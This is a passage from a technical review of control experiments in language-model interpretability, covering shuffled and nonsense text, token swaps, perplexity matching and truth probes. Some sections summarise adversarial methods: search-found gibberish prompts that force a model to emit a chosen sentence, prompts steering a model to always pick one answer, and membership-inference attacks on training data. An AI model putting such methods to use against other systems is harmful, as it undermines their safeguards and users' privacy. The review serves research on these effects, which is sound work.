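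Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a model trained on shuffled text still had some information about word order. They ran ordinary sentences through several models and trained a classifier to predict from two words' activations which word came first. The classifier was about 81% accurate on the normal model, 65% to 72% on the model trained on shuffled text, and close to chance on the model without position embeddings.

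The main leak arose because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If the tokenizer splits "threatened" into "threat" and "ened", the two pieces stay together wherever the word lands. The model can therefore learn that neighbouring positions are related, which also helps it later with ordinary text. Short sentences leak information too, because they keep more of their original word pairs.

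Shuffling the tokens themselves weakened the pattern in the position embeddings but didn't remove it. Ravishankar and colleagues attributed the remaining pattern to sentence length. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, so a word partly indicates how far away the end of the sentence is. They tested this explanation in small models trained on random words. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences had separate word-frequency distributions, but not when all the words came from one distribution.

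They also found tasks on which shuffled training hurt more. In one kind, the model must work out who "he" is in a sentence like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The answer depends on who did the explaining, which the word order shows. On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where chance is 50%. The average loss was 8.1 points over the tasks they considered most sensitive to context.

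RoBERTa's base version has only 125 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what current models do with word order. They are still a useful warning that a shuffle removes only the order information a researcher has checked for, and that a high score on shuffled text may only mean that the test was easy.

### Invented words and absurd sentences

Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but breaks the syntax. Testing whether a syntax probe really detects syntax requires the reverse, which is to keep the syntax and change the vocabulary. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had the right ending for its place, so the correct parse tree stayed the same.

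The perceptron probe predicts which words are linked in the parse tree. On sentences with invented words, the percentage of links it got right fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors and position information by 20.4 points.

The structural probe predicts the number of steps between two words in a sentence's syntax tree, and is scored by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true distances. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links. When nonsense words replaced real ones, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%) and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

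The probes therefore relied partly on word meaning. A probe can link "ate" and "pizza" by their meanings alone, without using grammar. This doesn't show that the models lack syntax, just as the test-awareness probes that learned format didn't show that models lack test awareness. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say a fair test of the models would also train the probes on sentences with invented words, but they had too few such words to do this.

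The drop may also have occurred because the models had never seen these words. Chervenak avoided this problem in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* by using real words in absurd combinations. For each sentence, a program generated ten versions with new content words of the same grammatical type. It then measured how strongly each pair of new words was associated in the corpus and kept the version whose strongest association was lowest.

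The structural probe on BERT recovered 76.4% of the links in the original sentences and 52.4% in the absurd ones. For 68 sentences that two human raters had judged to have the same structure as the originals, its recovery rate fell from 78.2% to 56.6%. These drops of 24 and 22 points are larger than the 12 points that BERT lost with invented words, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result. But the two studies used different probes and sentences. Real words may also lower recovery more because they have misleading associations, while invented words have few associations.

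Chervenak found that the probe's performance dropped more on links between two content words than on links between a content word and a function word (p = 0.041), as one would expect if the probe relied on meaning. But some links between "a" or "the" and a noun also failed. In one sentence, the probe stopped linking "a" to "share" and linked it to "$14" instead. Meaning should matter little for such links, so part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the sentences.

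### Random text of equal length

Random text is useful when the suspected confound is prompt length. Few-shot prompts, for example, include solved examples before the question. These examples usually help but sometimes make a model worse. One explanation is that they push the model's activations away from the right answer. If so, larger shifts should do more harm.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, pointed out that the few-shot prompts were also five to eight times as long. To separate the two effects, he compared each model's activation h₀ for the bare question with its activation h₁ for the longer prompt:

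shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

He measured this shift once with real examples and once with random text of the same length in their place. Subtracting the second value from the first gives what he calls the content delta. These are the results for three of the twelve models on a task of sorting news by topic:

| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Change in accuracy from examples |
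|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | +47.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 points |

Random text alone produced 79% of Llama's shift but only 14% of Granite's. Across all the models, the share ranged from 11% to 79%.

Among the ten models with usable answers, those whose activations changed more because of the examples' content tended to gain more from the examples. The rank correlation between content delta and benefit was +0.65 (p = 0.043). If larger shifts did more harm, the correlation would be negative.

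The correlation was positive even without the control, so the control reversed the expected sign but not an observed one. Ovcharov reports an uncontrolled correlation of +0.20, but the rank correlation computed from his published values is about +0.41. About two thirds of the rise from 0.41 to 0.65 with the control comes from Llama, which moves from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. With so few models, a single one can change the correlation a great deal. Ovcharov reports that leaving out Granite lowers the correlation to 0.50, but his published values give about 0.86.

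The subtraction also assumes that the effects of length and content add up. Suppose the bare question gives the activation (1, 0), random text moves it to (0.8, 0.6), and real examples move it to (0.8, −0.6). Both shifts are 0.2 in cosine distance, so the content delta is zero, although the two longer prompts have very different activations. Measuring the distance between the two activations directly would give 0.72.

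Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in syntax and token frequencies as well as content. If the activations shift because the text is unusual, the control overstates the effect of length and understates the effect of content. He suggests adding shuffled examples, which would at least keep the vocabulary, and examples with wrong labels.

Shuffles can also serve as one control among many. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested how well language models' activations predict brain recordings of people following speech or films. The controls included shuffled token order, shuffled blocks within a story, random vectors and shifts in time. Predictions often beat a simple baseline, but only 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure also passed a test against the matched controls. Jia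 compared each result with whichever control did best, so the total doesn't show how many results the shuffles alone would have eliminated.

### Strange text or missing structure

All five kinds of damage make a text strange, and Haller and colleagues' results suggest that strangeness alone can lower a probe's scores. Text that is strange but keeps its structure can separate this effect from the effect of missing structure. "The young cashier, the angry driver threatened with a hammer" rearranges the words of the original sentence into an unusual order without changing its meaning. If a harm probe's score falls on the shuffled sentence but not on this one, missing structure is the better explanation. If it falls equally on both, strangeness is enough to explain the drop. The comparison is stricter if the two versions have similar perplexity, since a full shuffle is usually stranger than an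 unusual but grammatical order.

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a grammar probe could succeed by detecting probability. To control for this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained one set of probes on data that reversed the relationship. They took the grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. A probe that learned probability from these sentences should fail on ordinary ones.

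Across 25 models, the largest drop in average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved by up to 6.12 points. So these probes mostly don't depend on how probable a sentence is. Li and Kim also tested activations from just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, and found no signal beyond noise.

The probes weren't completely specific to grammar. In a further test, probes trained on one grammatical contrast also distinguished sentences by properties unrelated to grammar, such as plausibility or truth, in 11.2% of cases. They distinguished other grammatical contrasts in 55.9% of cases.

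Shuffled text can also serve as training data. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from ones they had damaged by inserting or deleting random tokens or by shuffling five neighbouring tokens. Such a probe could easily have learned to detect improbable text, especially since the activations also contained much of the information needed to predict a sentence's probability.

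Two results suggest that the probe didn't simply track sentence probability. It was better than probability at recognising grammatical sentences in existing benchmarks, but worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark.

Another way to separate the explanations is to make the shuffled text look normal again. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most likely order of each set of shuffled words. Shuffling had lowered performance on nearly all the tasks, but after reordering, the drop was small or absent. The reordered text contains no information that wasn't in the shuffled words, so at least some of the original drop came from the unfamiliar form. However, the most likely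 order is often the correct one, so reordering may also make the meaning easier to recover. Sinha and colleagues object that syntax concerns the actual order of a sentence, not the most likely one.

Researchers can also avoid strange text by comparing ordinary sentences that have the same grammatical pattern but different meanings. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did this with pairs such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They averaged the activations of sentences with the same pattern and removed the resulting direction from the activations of other sentences. A probe's accuracy at recognising the pattern fell from 85% to 10%. Removing the direction for a randomly chosen pattern reduced it only to 81%, so the loss depended on which pattern they removed. They tested meaning by checking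 whether a sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest matches, and the success rate rose from 85% to 90% after they removed the sentence's own pattern.

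## Token swaps and machine-made gibberish prompts

Shuffling a sentence or replacing most of its words changes its meaning, structure and perplexity together. A token swap changes much less, because the researcher replaces only one token. They then measure the effect again to see whether it depended on the token's meaning or on that exact token.

### Swapping a token for its nearest neighbour

Every token has an embedding, the vector that a model looks up for it before the first layer. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so one way to find a replacement with roughly the same meaning is to take the token whose embedding is most similar. For a token t, the nearest neighbour is the other token s with the highest cosine similarity

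cos(s, t) = (eₛ · eₜ) / (‖eₛ‖ ‖eₜ‖)

where eₛ and eₜ are the two embeddings. If an effect depends on approximate meaning, most of it should survive this swap. If it depends on the exact string, it should vanish.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on "angry" in "The angry driver threatened the young cashier with a hammer". The feature might track anger, or just the word "angry". The table uses invented two-number embeddings to show how active each kind of feature would be after "angry" is swapped for another word. A random word in the same place gives an activation of 1.

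| Token | Embedding | Cosine with "angry" | Feature for anger | Feature for the word "angry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | (3, 4) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Angry | (6, 7) | 0.998 | 6 | 6 |
| calm | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| furious | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 5 | 1 |

"Furious" separates the two explanations because the anger feature keeps (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 80% of its effect, while the word feature keeps none. But the rule picks "Angry", which differs from the original word only in case, so both features keep their full effect. If the researcher excludes changes of case, the rule picks "calm", and both features lose all of their effect.

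Real vocabularies cause both problems. They contain many spelling variants of the same word, which make an effect look more semantic than it is. They also contain antonyms that occur in similar contexts, which make an effect look more dependent on the exact string. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of ways to alter text, adds that a token has only one embedding even if it has several senses, so a neighbour often matches the wrong sense. Embeddings adjusted so that only synonyms lie close together give better replacements. *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes further filters, such as requiring the same part of speech and a minimum cosine similarity, but neither of these would remove an antonym such as "calm".

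A neighbouring token can be rarer than the original or fit the sentence badly, which raises perplexity. If the effect then shrinks, the unusual text may be the cause.

### Other swaps

If an effect persists after a token is swapped for its nearest neighbour, the token may not matter at all, in which case the effect would persist after any swap. The researcher therefore also needs to test at least one swap with an unrelated token.

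| Replacement | What it keeps | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Rough meaning, often spelling | Word sense, fit with the sentence |
| Random token | Position and number of tokens | Meaning, frequency, fit with the sentence |
| Random token of similar frequency | Position, number of tokens, rarity | Meaning, fit with the sentence |
| Token proposed by a language model | Fit with the sentence | Meaning |

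Language models can produce fluent replacements that reverse the meaning. If BERT fills the gap in "The movie was ___", it may insert "bad" where the original had "great". To avoid this, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, left the word in place but randomly set about 70% of its embedding to zero, so BERT still had some information about its meaning.

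Researchers can also change the meaning while keeping the token count fixed. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared reversing the relation between two people with renaming Alice and Bob to Clara and David. Both edits kept the same number of tokens, in total and in each possible answer. Reversing the relation affected the geometry of late activations in two models, but the paper used only 30 pairs of examples for one and 20 for the other. Reversing the relation also changes which answer is correct, and the measure depends on that, so some of the effect may come from the new label.

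The opposite control keeps the text identical and changes its tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one fixed way, but the same text can be split into many other token sequences. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split single tokens in 20 sentences and measured how well OLMo-2-7B still predicted a chosen continuation. Across 526 splits, the median change in negative log-probability was +0.11, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. The largest increase was +4.02, which makes it about 56 times less likely. In 39% of the splits, the continuation became more likely.

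Wolf and colleagues then added up to 20 extra splits to each of 16 sentences. Of the variance in the results, 36% came from a rise common to all the sentences, 43% from differences between sentences and 21% from the choice of tokens to split. Unusual tokens alone can therefore change a model's predictions, and the size of the change depends heavily on the sentence. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that replacing a reserved token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text changed a model's behaviour, and that cosine similarity didn't reliably predict the outcome.

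### Prompts that people can't read

Search algorithms can find strings that look like gibberish but work as prompts. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues took ordinary prompts and searched for other strings that led a model to give similar responses. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a string that ended in "cation of stars efect". By their measure, this string reproduced the model's responses to the original prompt more closely than GPT-4's readable reconstruction did, which was "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

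There are at least three possible explanations for why a machine-made gibberish prompt affects a model. The string may carry content, in garbled words such as "efect" or in associations that people don't notice. It may contain odd tokens that were rare in training and that the model handles unpredictably. Or the model may process gibberish by a separate route from ordinary language. These explanations can overlap, since a rare token may also carry content.

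If a gibberish prompt works because of its content, replacing its tokens with near-synonyms should preserve the effect, and replacing them with unrelated tokens should destroy it. If rare tokens are enough, unrelated tokens of similar frequency should also work. No published study seems to have run all four swaps on the same gibberish prompts, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons. Swaps can't settle whether the model processes gibberish through a separate route, because answering that requires looking at activations.

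### Signs of a separate route

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human and machine-made prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. They used two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger model, the machine-made token strings retrieved the right answer 46% of the time and the human prompts 29%. Yet the machine-made prompts had an average perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human ones.

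Kervadec and colleagues also measured which units in the models' feed-forward layers each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A linear classifier could tell the types apart from the activations at any layer. The researchers suggested that the models had developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

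Differences in vocabulary could explain some of the low overlap. The human prompts for each task were near-paraphrases, so they probably shared more words with each other than with the gibberish. Comparing human prompts with shuffled versions of themselves would show how much overlap is lost when only the word order is unusual. At least one of the machine-made prompts also had recognisable content, since the one for retrieving continents contained the word "Antarctica".

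Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested the idea of a separate route more directly in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They found the units whose average activations differed most between ordinary prompts and their gibberish counterparts. A probe using only a few of these units could accurately separate the two kinds of prompt. They then set the units to zero, which should have disrupted gibberish much more than ordinary prompts if the units belonged to a route used only for gibberish.

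In most layers, zeroing the selected units changed the model's ten most likely next tokens about as much for gibberish as for the other prompts, though the researchers had expected gibberish to be more sensitive. Zeroing random units had a smaller effect, so the selected units did matter. The result counts against a separate route for gibberish through these units, although a unit with a large average difference between the two kinds of prompt may still contribute little to the response.

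The researchers' evidence on odd tokens is less conclusive. In the two models whose training data they could inspect, gibberish prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. Rare tokens may be poorly trained, which could make a search algorithm more likely to pick them. But one of the models had a vocabulary of whole words, and the search still found prompts such as "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", so word fragments aren't necessary. The researchers measured each token's influence by removing it, which doesn't show whether a different, equally rare token would have worked as well in its place.

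### Entropy and fragility

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, looked for structure in gibberish prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna models produce a particular sentence. For Llama-2-7B, these prompts were about as unlikely as random strings, with an average negative log-probability per token of 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random strings and 4.1 for ordinary prompts. This is why perplexity filters can catch such text.

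Entropy revealed a small difference. Cherepanova and Zou estimated the conditional entropy

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / p(x)]

where x is a token and y is the one after it. Lower values mean that a token is more predictable from the one before. Gibberish scored 13.08, random strings 13.35 and ordinary prompts 12.06, so gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to ordinary text. Repeated use of a few favourite tokens could produce this difference without anything resembling grammar.

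Some of those tokens had an understandable connection to the task. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences never did. Direct copying from the target sentence seems less important. On average, only about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens came from that sentence, and the number of copied tokens didn't significantly predict whether the prompt worked.

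Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the successful gibberish prompts fail, and moving at least four tokens made more than 95% fail. Prompts that worked through a few keywords alone would probably tolerate more damage. But Cherepanova and Zou counted a prompt as successful only if the response included the exact target sentence, and ordinary prompts may also fail this test after small changes.

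### Which swaps preserve the response

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues compared gibberish prompts with ordinary ones by replacing tokens with the marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the response more for the gibberish prompts, even when the original token looked irrelevant. However, the marker is itself a strange token, and strings that a search has closely tuned may be more sensitive to any strange token.

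Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, came closest to a full set of swaps. They studied 208 gibberish prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each matched with an ordinary prompt that produced the same continuation. After deleting tokens that weren't needed to produce the continuation, they replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data.

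For 76% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. An average of 303 replacements per token had this result, or about 3% of those tried, but the median was only 15. Some tokens could be replaced by many unrelated ones and apparently served as filler. Others could be replaced by only a few, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced.

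These results suggest that the effects of at least some tokens depend on their content. If an effect depends on the exact string "Tehran", replacing it with "Iran" shouldn't preserve the effect. Some replacements also changed the response sensibly. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". When a swap changed just one word of the continuation, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

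Rakotonirina and colleagues used only common tokens as replacements. Many of these worked as filler, which shows that filler tokens needn't be rare, but the experiment doesn't show whether a rare token could replace another rare one. They also didn't report how often replacing a token with its nearest neighbour preserved the response. They measured relatedness with word embeddings, which can place antonyms close together.

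The ordinary prompts behaved much the same way. The researchers could delete 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation, and the remaining tokens again included both filler and keywords. Shuffling the tokens in the shortened prompts almost always changed the continuation, for both gibberish and ordinary text. The fragility of gibberish prompts is therefore weak evidence that they work differently from ordinary ones.

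### Transfer to other models

A string that exploits one model's poorly trained tokens should usually fail on other models. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues gave 100 strings found with Vicuna-7B to a range of models, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 strings, Vicuna-7B itself on 71, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Most of the effect carried over to several unrelated models. Words left over from the readable prompts that the search started with may explain much of this.

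Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, added baselines that help show what information such strings contain. They turned short passages into gibberish from which two models could reconstruct the original, then asked ordinary questions about the passages. One set of passages described invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained simple maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that weren't used to create the gibberish.

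| Passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with extra characters | 54% | 27% |
| Gibberish found by search | 80% | 54% |

The gibberish kept many of the original words, but so did the shuffled passages, which did much worse. The search must have added or preserved something useful, perhaps by placing related words together. When the researchers barred the search from using the original words, the results were much worse, so those words probably carry most of the content.

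Duan and colleagues also made shorter passages by keeping only the most influential tokens. Four models answered 12% to 25% of the maths problems correctly with 70% of the tokens, 16% to 28% when random tokens were inserted into these passages, and 41% to 75% with the gibberish. This comparison can be unfair because the shortened passages may lack numbers needed for the answer. In the published example, Carly has 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14. The version with 70% of the tokens leaves out the 14, so no model could calculate the total from it, while the gibberish contains all three numbers. A better baseline would keep every number and keyword from the gibberish in the same order and replace only the other tokens.

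Fine-tuning gives separate evidence that gibberish prompts carry content. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 instruction-answer pairs, varying only the instructions. Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8% on a mixed benchmark with gibberish instructions, close to the 76.0% it scored with ordinary ones and well above its scores with random tokens (62.7%) or no instructions (63.1%). For Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the instructions lowered the score by only about two points, so the test had less power to detect whether they carried content.

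The paper's evidence about internal processing is weaker. Activations for the gibberish and the original became more similar as the models processed the question. But the question was the same in both cases, which could by itself make the activations converge. Putting the same question after an unrelated passage would show how much similarity the question creates. The researchers also used a structural probe to draw a plausible syntax tree for a gibberish sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found that such probes rely partly on word meaning, so the tree isn't good evidence that the model recovered the sentence's syntax.

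### Instructions without relevant content

A prompt can also change a model's answers without containing anything relevant to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions about unrelated subjects that would raise accuracy on benchmarks. They then tried instructions made mostly of meaningless characters. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.4% with the readable instructions and 55.2% with the gibberish, compared with 41.1% for the best standard prompt.

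The gibberish prompts still contained some English specifying the answer format, which may have been the useful part. Format affected the scores in at least some of the tests. With instructions found using multiple-choice medical questions, one small model got 0.1% of maths problems right, more likely because its answers were unusable than because it could not do the arithmetic. Testing the English alone would show whether the meaningless characters contributed anything.

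When prompts were meant to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, the model chose it 56.7% of the time with gibberish and 99.7% with readable instructions. Batorski and colleagues conclude that such specific control requires a coherent narrative. The gap was much smaller in the smallest Qwen model (63.0% against 68.2%), so their conclusion may not hold for every model.

Unlike the evil twins, the readable instructions mostly transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. This fits the idea that shared content helps a prompt transfer, because the twins retained parts of the original request, while the readable instructions were deliberately unrelated to the task. The two studies also differ in their models and searches, so the comparison is only suggestive.

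### Neighbour texts and training data

Swaps also help test whether a model has seen a text in training. A simple test is to check for a low loss, which is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, but short or predictable texts can have a low loss even if the model has never seen them.

Mattern and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each text with neighbour texts, which differ from it by one word. BERT proposed 100 neighbours for each text, using the partly hidden words described earlier. The test labels a text x as training data if

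L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ) < γ

where L is the loss, x̃ᵢ is one of the n neighbours, and γ is a threshold. Suppose one text has a loss of 2.0 and its neighbours average 2.1, while another has a loss of 3.0 and its neighbours average 3.8. Loss alone makes the first text look more familiar. The neighbour test picks the second, because its exact wording is much more likely than similar wordings.

They tested a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on half of each dataset. The table shows how much of the training data each test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other texts. Guessing would also identify 1% of the training data.

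| Dataset | Loss alone | Neighbour texts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Tweets | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| Wikipedia | 1.1% | 2.3% |

The neighbour test more than doubled the detection rate but still missed over 90% of the training texts. It can also wrongly flag a common phrase as a memorised text. Almost any one-word change to "the United States of America" produces a less likely phrase, even if the model learned the original from other documents. The control works only if the neighbours would be as likely as the original under a model that was not trained on the original.

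Differences between the two groups of texts can cause the same kind of error on a larger scale. If the training texts date from before a model's cutoff and the comparison texts from after it, a test can succeed by detecting new names and events. Differences in date and topic explained many positive results in later research on detecting training data. They are less likely to explain the results here, because both halves of each dataset came from the same collection. Neighbours keep most of a text's topic and date, but a swap can still raise the loss by different amounts in old and new texts. Researchers therefore also need to match the two groups before comparing their scores.

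## Matching texts on perplexity

Researchers often have no altered copies of a text to compare it with, and may have only two collections that differ both in meaning and in the probability a model assigns them. One remedy is to select texts with similar perplexity from each collection, or adjust the results for perplexity, and compare the probe's scores again. Any gap that came only from perplexity should disappear.

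### A detector that responds only to perplexity

Suppose a detector flags 80% of high-perplexity texts and 10% of low-perplexity texts, regardless of their meaning. A researcher runs it on 100 target texts, such as harmful prompts, and 100 comparison texts.

| | Target texts | Flagged | Comparison texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 90 | 72 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Low perplexity | 10 | 1 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
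| All | 100 | 73 (73%) | 100 | 24 (24%) |

Overall, the detector flags target texts three times as often as control texts, but within each row it flags both at the same rate. The overall difference is 49 percentage points because the share of texts with high perplexity is 70 points higher among target texts, and the detector flags high-perplexity texts 70 points more often than low-perplexity ones (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

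Comparing the groups row by row is called binning, and it works only if the bins are narrow enough. If the target texts in the upper bin have a typical perplexity of 900 and the comparison texts have one of 300, the detector may still flag more of the target texts there.

Pairing matches each target text with a comparison text of nearly the same perplexity and drops the texts left unmatched. Here it gives 20 high-perplexity pairs and 10 low-perplexity pairs, and the detector flags about 17 of the 30 texts in each group. Pairing therefore removes the gap, but it also discards 140 of the 200 texts.

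Reweighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts. To give the comparison group the same mix as the target group, each of its high-perplexity texts counts 90/20 = 4.5 times and each low-perplexity text 10/80 = 0.125 times. The comparison rate becomes

(16 × 4.5 + 8 × 0.125) / 100 = 73%

which equals the target rate. Now 20 texts carry most of the weight, so the estimate is noisier. A standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives an effective sample of about 25 texts instead of 100.

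Regression fits an equation such as

flagged = a + b·x + c·t

where x is the text's perplexity (usually its logarithm) and t is 1 for target texts and 0 for comparison texts. The coefficient c estimates the gap that remains once perplexity is accounted for. With x = 1 for high perplexity and 0 for low, the example gives a = 0.1, b = 0.7 and c = 0.

Regression uses all the data, but its result depends on the shape of the curve assumed to relate perplexity to the detector's output. Suppose a detector flags every text with a log-perplexity of 2 or more. The comparison texts have values of 0, 1 and 2, and the target texts have values of 2, 3 and 4. A straight-line fit gives c = 0.17, so the detector seems to flag target texts 17 percentage points more often than their perplexity explains. In fact, perplexity fully determines what it flags, and at 2, the only value the groups share, it flags the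 texts from both.

### Truth and likely text

True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might be detecting probable text. Marks and Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) with a dataset of non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Probes trained on this dataset worked fairly well on simple statements about cities, where true statements were also more probable. They did poorly in general, especially where truth and probability were unrelated or opposed. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models encode something about truth beyond how plausible a text is. A truth probe could still use probability wherever it helps, which is why von Klinski and colleagues later tested lie detectors on false answers that were more probable than the true ones.

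When Haller and colleagues retrained truth probes on edited statements, the drop in AUROC varied with the method and the model. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements, two kinds of probe and a method that asks the model directly all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell for all three as perplexity rose, and it fell fastest for the method that asks the model directly. Most of the ten models showed a similar pattern, but AUROC barely fell for the smaller of the two Gemma models on these statements, and neither Gemma model showed a clear drop on statements from MMLU.

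The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had the steepest decline in AUROC relative to the rise in perplexity. This may be partly due to the measure itself. If the same typo raises a larger model's perplexity by less, an equal drop in AUROC gives a steeper slope.

The edits may also change a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues made one to five random character changes per statement. One changed letter can turn "Tehran is the capital of Iran" into "Tehran is the capital of Iraq", which is false but keeps its "true" label. More typos raise perplexity and also make such errors more likely, so AUROC would fall as perplexity rises even if the model handled unusual spelling perfectly. Machine translation can introduce similar errors in names and technical terms.

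Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity can't explain that drop. The cause could be translation errors, weaker knowledge in French and Spanish, or a kind of unfamiliarity that perplexity doesn't measure. Negating the statements changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes, so editing a statement doesn't necessarily lower AUROC.

Haller and colleagues also checked the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. AUROC was higher on these but fell about as steeply. The decline is therefore not limited to facts the model never knew, but this check doesn't show that the edited statements still conveyed the facts. Keeping only edited statements that a careful reader could still judge correctly would address this. The choice of layer may also add to the decline, because the researchers picked the best layer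 on the original statements and used it for every edited version. If typos shift the information to a different layer, this method would miss it.

### Unfamiliar names and famous fictions

A grammatical, correctly spelled sentence can still be unfamiliar if it mentions things the model has never encountered. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Unfamiliar statements used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements used well-known imaginary places and things, such as Bikini Bottom.

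Researchers trained probes on 16 models to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one kind of statement as true, retrained the probes on the same activations, and counted how many classifications changed. As a control, they did the same with random vectors that had the same mean and variance as real activations.

| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
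|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar statements | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The paper's counts give 9.0% rather than 8.2% for fictional word definitions, but unfamiliar statements still disturbed the probes most in every subject.

Unfamiliar statements produced activations closer to those of true statements than fictional statements did. On a measure of distance between distributions, unfamiliar statements lay 0.33 to 0.58 from true ones, and fictional statements lay 1.30 to 2.28 away. This may explain the results in the table. A linear probe can usually add a distant group to the "true" side without moving the boundary much, but it has to redraw the boundary to add a group that lies close to both the true and the false statements.

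Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The invented names had nearly the same letter patterns as the real ones, so odd spelling is an unlikely cause. But the fictional names had different letter patterns, and there were fewer fictional statements (2,448 in word definitions, compared with 3,500 unfamiliar ones), so relabelling them changed less of the training data. Using equal numbers of unfamiliar and fictional statements, matched on perplexity, would show how much of the difference depends on familiarity.

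The experiment also shows only how a probe changes when its labels change. The models' activations stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar names make a model less able to tell true from false.

### Judges that favour their own output

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade models' answers, and such judges sometimes grade their own answers too generously. A judge may do this because it recognises its own writing, or because it gives higher grades to any text to which it assigns high probability, which usually includes its own.

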